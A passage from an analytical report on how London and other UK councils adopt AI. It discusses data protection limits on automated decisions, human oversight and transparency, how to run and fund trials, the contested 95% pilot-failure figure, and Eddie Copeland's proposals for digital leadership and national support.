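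According to Shoosmiths, data protection law as of 1 January 2026 restricted "solely automated" decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as refusing someone a benefit or housing. An organisation could make such a decision only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person consented. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removes most of these limits once the relevant part takes effect, which Shoosmiths expected in early 2026. The limits remain for special category data, which includes information about health and ethnicity. After the change, a council could fully automate many decisions about parking or council tax, but probably far fewer in social care, where records contain a lot of health information.

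Under the new Act, people can still contest an automated decision, give their side and ask for human intervention. The council must also explain the logic behind the decision in terms they can understand. Shoosmiths thinks this duty may put many organisations off full automation, because even developers can't truly explain some AI models.

Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and doesn't simply rubber-stamp it. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), considers many common assumptions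 about human oversight too optimistic. UKAuthority's *LOTI looks at humans in the loop in AI deployments* lists LOTI's concerns about whether the officer has the skills and time to make good decisions, and whether the system is transparent enough to oversee. Putting a human in the lead is a sound principle, but a council isn't following it if the officer has too many cases to review properly, such as 200 a day.

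### Scrutiny from outside the council

Lewisham council in south-east London has internal controls on AI that residents can't see. Stein (2026), in *Hi, how can I help?*, an article for the local news site Salamander News, reports that all council staff have access to Copilot. The council told her that it has an AI policy covering privacy, bias and human oversight, but refused to let her see it. Its IT service approves new projects, and information governance staff help to oversee AI. No committee of councillors oversees it, and officers don't report AI activity to councillors. Stein doesn't identify anyone harmed by the council's AI, but complains that nobody outside the council could find out if someone had been. Neighbouring Southwark has published its policy and reports on its progress to meetings of the IT service it shares with Lewisham and Brent.

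Copeland hasn't commented on Lewisham in this work, but the council appears to follow at least some of his advice about information governance. That advice wouldn't require the council to publish anything.

Other boroughs are only somewhat more open. Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026) searched official documents, news reports, surveys and logs of freedom of information requests to map AI in London's 32 boroughs. They found published AI documents or strategies in 11 boroughs and oversight boards in four, with three more boards in progress. Only four boroughs had an entry in the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the national register of algorithms that public bodies use. Councils, unlike central government, don't have to use the register. The researchers may have missed some documents, which residents would probably not find either.

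Copeland supports some outside scrutiny. In the podcast for BABLE he praises boroughs that are setting up AI ethics committees with external experts to think through unintended consequences. Such a committee can stop a bad idea early, but it is less likely to discover that a tool approved last year now gives worse answers to people who write in poor English, unless it gets regular results and can ask for more. His 2018 proposal to give auditors a working copy of the tool would be a better way to find such problems. It would also cost more, so his old idea of ranking algorithms by risk is worth reviving with it. Auditors could then concentrate on tools that rank homeless families rather than those that format meeting notes.

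Bath and North East Somerset Council explains on its website that AI drafts some notes and documents, that a qualified officer approves the final version, and that services check outputs for quality and bias. Residents have to trust that these checks happen, but they know what to ask about.

The right to challenge a decision is the least secure of these protections, because the strongest version applies only to solely automated decisions. If an officer properly considers an AI recommendation and agrees with it, the resident has no right to contest the result under those rules. Shoosmiths notes that a general right to object to the use of personal data often remains. If a resident objects, the council has to show compelling grounds for continuing, so a person must review at least the practice, if not the individual decision. The council must tell people about this right, but someone refused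 a housing transfer has little reason to use it if they don't know that software ranked their application.

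## Trials, leadership and national policy

In his May 2026 post, Copeland asks councils whether they are any good at experimenting. He thinks their rules and habits sometimes make it very hard, and much of his practical advice on trials is about making it easier.

### Small steps and the business case

Copeland expects little from adding AI to a process a council has used for ten years. He wants councils to rebuild some services with AI as one tool among many. For example, if drafts pile up waiting for one manager's approval, a council could let experienced staff sign off simple cases and test that change together with the drafting tool.

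Copeland wants councils to try new tools and methods in "micro-increments". In his analogy, leaders describe an island they want to reach and judge their teams by how well the teams keep correcting course towards it. With a drafting tool, this might mean testing it in one team for two weeks, fixing a few problems, then testing it in a second team.

Usually, by contrast, a team has to state the benefits and return on investment it expects before it can start. Copeland calls this the "fantasy business case". He accepts it where all the parameters are known, but says that most council work isn't like that and that AI's constant changes make forecasting even harder, so the team has to make up a number.

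Copeland is right about the forecast, but a council still has to decide whether to spend the money, and he doesn't say what the team should submit instead. A finance director could ask for the most the trial could cost, its end date and the saving needed to cover the tool's cost, none of which requires a prediction. If a licence costs £240 a year and an hour of staff time costs £24 (both invented figures), the tool has to save ten usable hours a year, and the council can use the trial to check whether it does.

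Copeland also says councils will never have compelling evidence for expanding a trial unless they record a good baseline and measure the change. A baseline may not be enough, because results can improve for other reasons, as Birmingham's email backlog probably did before its new tool went live. A similar team without the tool would make a better comparison. Many councils need help with evaluation. In the LGA's 2025 survey, 58% of those buying AI from suppliers said knowing how to evaluate products was a moderate or great barrier.

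LOTI uses its Sandbox Method, which isn't specific to AI, to test ideas that are too risky to try on a live service. Researchers interview residents and staff, and actors then perform the service as a resident experiences it, in front of people from councils, the NHS, charities and companies. The audience proposes changes, and a later performance includes them. In October 2024 LOTI staged the stories of two Londoners trying to get social care, and by the end of January the participants had come up with six ideas. Copeland says on LOTI's website that the method "completely de-risks" trials of radical services, but this is true only while the trials stay on stage. One of the ideas was to mobilise volunteers on a large scale, and a performance can't show how many would turn up.

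### The 95% figure

Copeland cites Forbes for the figure that 95% of AI initiatives never get beyond the pilot. The figure almost certainly comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project on AI agents. Fortune (2025) made it famous that August, and Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who examined the report in detail, lists Forbes among the outlets that repeated it.

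The 95% figure is for custom AI tools built for particular tasks. Of the organisations studied, 60% had evaluated such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. Most of the other 95% therefore never ran a pilot. Wiblin points out that about a quarter of those that did succeeded, although MIT NANDA also calls 95% the failure rate. The standard for success was also high, since users or executives had to report a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. General chatbots, which are closer to the assistants most councils have been trying, went from pilot to implementation about 83% of the time.

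Even the corrected figure is weakly supported. Fortune reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, but PPC Land reported interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of over 300 public AI projects. Wiblin thinks the 5% probably represents two or three organisations. He also says all four authors were developing or selling the kind of AI agent technology they recommend as the solution. Local government wasn't among the sectors they compared.

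Copeland's advice doesn't depend on the 95% figure, which councils should stop quoting. Even if only three pilots in four fail, a council still needs to know which one worked. Survey respondents also rated resistance to new tools as the most common barrier to expanding a pilot, which fits his view that the organisation is harder to change than the software.

### Returns across several trials

Some leadership teams have told Copeland that they have time for only one innovation this year, and that it must work and produce cashable savings. He thinks this standard is impossibly high. He suggests instead trying several things at once and measuring their combined return.

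An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a trial costs £10,000 and has a 20% chance of saving £100,000. Ten such trials cost £100,000 and save £200,000 on average. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). There is a 27% chance that exactly one succeeds, which would only cover the costs, and a 62% chance that at least two succeed, which would leave the council better off.

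| Illustration | Cost | Average saving | Chance of no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | £10,000 | £20,000 | 80% |
| Ten independent trials | £100,000 | £200,000 | 11% |
| Ten trials that share one old system | £100,000 | £200,000 | 50% |

The average return per pound is the same in every row. Running more trials only lowers the chance that the council ends up with nothing, and it doesn't lower that chance by much unless the trials fail for different reasons.

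In the last row, all ten tools need data from the same legacy system, and there is a 50% chance that they can't get it. If they can, each trial has a 40% chance of success, so its overall chance is still 20%. But half the time, every trial fails. Poor data that all the tools rely on would have the same effect. A council in this position should test the connection to the legacy system before it pays for ten trials.

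Ten trials also need ten baselines and people to run them, and 52% of councils in the LGA survey named lack of staff capacity as a barrier to AI. In his article for The MJ, Copeland suggests that councils in a region share out the work, so that one tests AI on social care emails while another tests it on housing complaints. If boroughs use different systems, they are less likely to fail together, but a success in one may be harder to repeat in another. Copeland complains that councils now too often share "just the press release version" of their work, without the detail others need to copy it.

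Copeland's review of the year to June 2026 (LOTI, 2026) mentions dozens of new AI uses that members had tried. It doesn't give their total cost, what they saved or how many failed, which he would need to judge them as a portfolio. LOTI could set an example by publishing those figures.

### A digital expert on the top team

A trial that changes how several departments work needs support from someone senior. Copeland argued in LOTI's *The future of local government digital leadership* (May 2025) that each council should have a digital expert on its top team. He was responding to the Blueprint for modern digital government, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had published that January. The Blueprint called for every public sector organisation to have a digital leader on its executive committee and a digital non-executive director on its board "by 2026 at the latest".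 DSIT still had to consult on which organisations this would cover, but expected it to cover most. Copeland wanted councils to do it whether or not it became compulsory.

His main reason is that councils otherwise risk using digital methods for individual projects but not in their overall strategy. He also says that too many councils leave cyber security to the IT department, although an attack can be devastating. He notes that companies have had digital leaders on their management boards for years, but he does not compare councils with and without such a leader.

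Copeland says the digital leader should sit with the chief executive and the other strategic directors, and should be responsible for data, business intelligence, the council's software, workplace technology and service transformation. The role could also include customer service and human resources. The person needs real expertise in service design and organisational change as well as technology, so a council shouldn't just add "Digital" to an existing director's title. He suggests looking first at the council's current chief digital or information officer, who may need training and mentoring because few have worked at that level.

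The non-executive post is harder to fit in because councils don't have non-executive boards. A cabinet member could take responsibility for digital matters, but Copeland notes that elected politicians don't usually give the outside advice and challenge expected of a non-executive director. He suggests that external specialists could do this regularly, and that in London they could come from an organisation like LOTI.

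This proposal is in tension with his later warning, in 2026, that councils "can't delegate public sector reform to their IT department". A powerful digital director might make it easier for the other directors to do that. Councils could prevent this by making the director of social care, for example, jointly responsible for the results of any AI trial in social care.

In the LGA survey, 56% of responding councils said that a lack of staff capabilities was a barrier to AI, second only to a lack of funding at 62%. Among those buying from suppliers, 66% struggled to work out where AI could add value. The exact percentages don't mean much, because the response rate was low and about 30% of the responses were carried over from an earlier survey without an update. The LGA's remedy partly differs from Copeland's. It trains senior managers from other professions who now run services that depend heavily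 on data and technology. A council probably needs both, since one expert can't redesign every service.

### What Copeland asks of national government

Copeland wants the government to support more regional bodies like LOTI. He argued for this in February 2025, after ministers announced a fund for public service reform that encouraged regions to "test and learn". Councils can run joint projects for a while, he wrote, but these tend to fizzle out because they rely on goodwill and on people who already have busy jobs. He therefore wants money for permanent teams as well as projects. He prefers regional bodies to a single national one because a council cares more about flood data from its neighbours than from the other end of the country, and because he thinks it is much easier to agree on a technology within a region.

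In March 2026 he also asked for investment in more experimental work and for help changing how the public sector commissions services. His example is the Tribe Project, a scheme to make more care available locally. He says it has strong evidence behind it, but it benefits both councils and the NHS, and neither can easily take responsibility for funding it. Some officials have also told him that the law can require a council to guarantee a result, which is difficult if the service relies on volunteers. He doesn't offer a solution to that problem.

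In the same post, Copeland proposes centres where people would work full time on designing new kinds of public service, the work he calls Bucket 2. Each region could take on one major problem and share its solution with the rest of the country. By July, LOTI was planning to set up a Centre for New Public Services itself, as a shared space for boroughs, charities and companies. Copeland made the case for it in his September post for LOTI. Neither the March post nor the July one gives a budget for such a centre or specifies a role for AI in it.

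Copeland may not have published any views on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. None of the summaries of his LOTI posts from May 2024 to July 2026 mentions it.

### What the government has done

The deadline for appointing digital leaders has almost passed. The government also wanted organisations to publish who their digital leaders were, according to the Local Government Association's *Blueprint for a Modern Digital Government*. Figures on how many councils have appointed one are hard to find, as is any sign that the government has enforced the requirement.

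National teams for councils have made more visible progress. On 22 November 2025 the Government Digital Service launched GDS Local, a unit that works with councils on shared technology, data and access to national products such as the GOV.UK app. GDS admitted it had previously had little to do with councils' digital work. By April 2026 it had published a model of the systems a council uses, as a first step towards agreeing what good ones look like. GDS (2026) reported that about a quarter of the people on its AI training programme came from local government. These preparations are useful, but they don't yet show that any service has improved.

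The housing ministry has a separate Local AI team, which builds tools centrally and helps spread those that councils have developed. Its director of AI describes this work in *Collaboration as critical infrastructure* (Smith, 2026). Many councils are paying to investigate and approve similar transcription tools, so the team has built its own, Local Transcribe, which it was piloting with 500 housing and homelessness officers as of June 2026.

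National politics has also moved towards local control. By 13 July 2026, LocalGov's *Think tank* page was calling Andy Burnham the prime minister-in-waiting. Eichler (2026) wrote in *Think tank calls for more devolution and digitisation to fix public services* that a think tank official who had reportedly been advising Burnham had just published a paper on giving local areas more responsibility and widening access through digital tools. In August the government set out its plans for devolution and public services in Rewiring the State. In New Local's response, *A new era of possibility*, Pollard and Randle (2026) called the plans bold and said they would fundamentally change where power lies.

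In December, the Cabinet Office's *One size fits none* (2026) announced the first practical step, a pilot to give local leaders more flexibility in designing services. *Five areas to pilot 'Total Place' joined-up services* (Eichler, 2026) reports that five areas will test a "Total Place" approach, joining up services and pooling funding. This is close to what Copeland wants from commissioning. If councils and the NHS pooled their money, a project like Tribe could apply to a single budget. However, the pilot is not an AI policy and does not fund a Centre for New Public Services.

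### Objections to his proposals

LOTI would benefit from much of what Copeland recommends. It gets most of its income from boroughs' fees, and he suggests LOTI or bodies like it for the outside advice, the regional experiments and the new centre. He may still be right, since he knows from running LOTI what collaboration takes, but his case needs better evidence. He cites an estimate by the GLA, which helps to fund LOTI, that LOTI's work on data sharing had saved about £1.4m by November 2023. That is less than a year and a half of LOTI's current income, after more than four years of work, though the estimate leaves out the value of LOTI's other work. Before paying for copies of LOTI around the country, the government should commission an independent evaluation, and it should let other organisations compete to run the centre.

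Regional bodies could also duplicate national ones. Smith's map of national support for councils already includes Local AI, Local Digital, Digital Planning, GDS Local and the Cabinet Office's Test, Learn and Grow programme. Before most of this work had started, Miller already wanted the different teams to be clear about their roles. The Local Government Association proposes a national centre within its own organisation and regional hubs in existing authorities, so it also has an interest in what it recommends. Connected Places Catapult's *ROTI and NOTI* recommends regional offices modelled on LOTI to run short pilots, and a national office to collect the results and help others reuse them.

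Copeland is probably too pessimistic about national technology. Miller reports that 60 councils use LocalGov Drupal, shared software for council websites that began with national funding. He also says that such successes are few and that other projects from the same programme struggled to get past their early stages. It makes sense to do a job nationally when it is the same everywhere. One team can check a transcription tool's security for every council, and the Local Government Association thinks councils could make significant savings by buying more together. Regions are better placed to arrange data sharing between neighbours and to find out why a tool that works in one borough fails in the next. LOTI's own study of AI agents found that boroughs could share components instead of buying a different product for each service, and some of those components could well be national.

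The hardest objection to answer is that a council close to insolvency can't wait for uncertain returns. Copeland replies that current services will never meet demand in some areas, so a council that only makes cuts will be back in the same position next year. This is a good argument for somebody to experiment, but not for every council. In the illustration above, running ten independent trials still leaves an 11% chance of losing the whole £100,000, and any savings might arrive after the budget has run out.

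Such a council would do better to copy uses of AI that have already saved money elsewhere. These are rarer than the publicity suggests, since only 21% of councils using or exploring AI told the LGA that it had saved them money. Bristol expects to save £680,000 a year by 2026/27 by replacing its traditional phone system with one that uses generative AI, according to Smith. If it does, a council in trouble could follow with much less risk. Copeland partly accepts this argument. He says it is implausible to ask each organisation to invent new kinds of service when most have neither the money nor the tolerance for risk. His case for national funding is therefore stronger than his case for asking every council to run its own portfolio, because the government has the money to let several regions fail at something, unlike a council about to issue a Section 114 notice.
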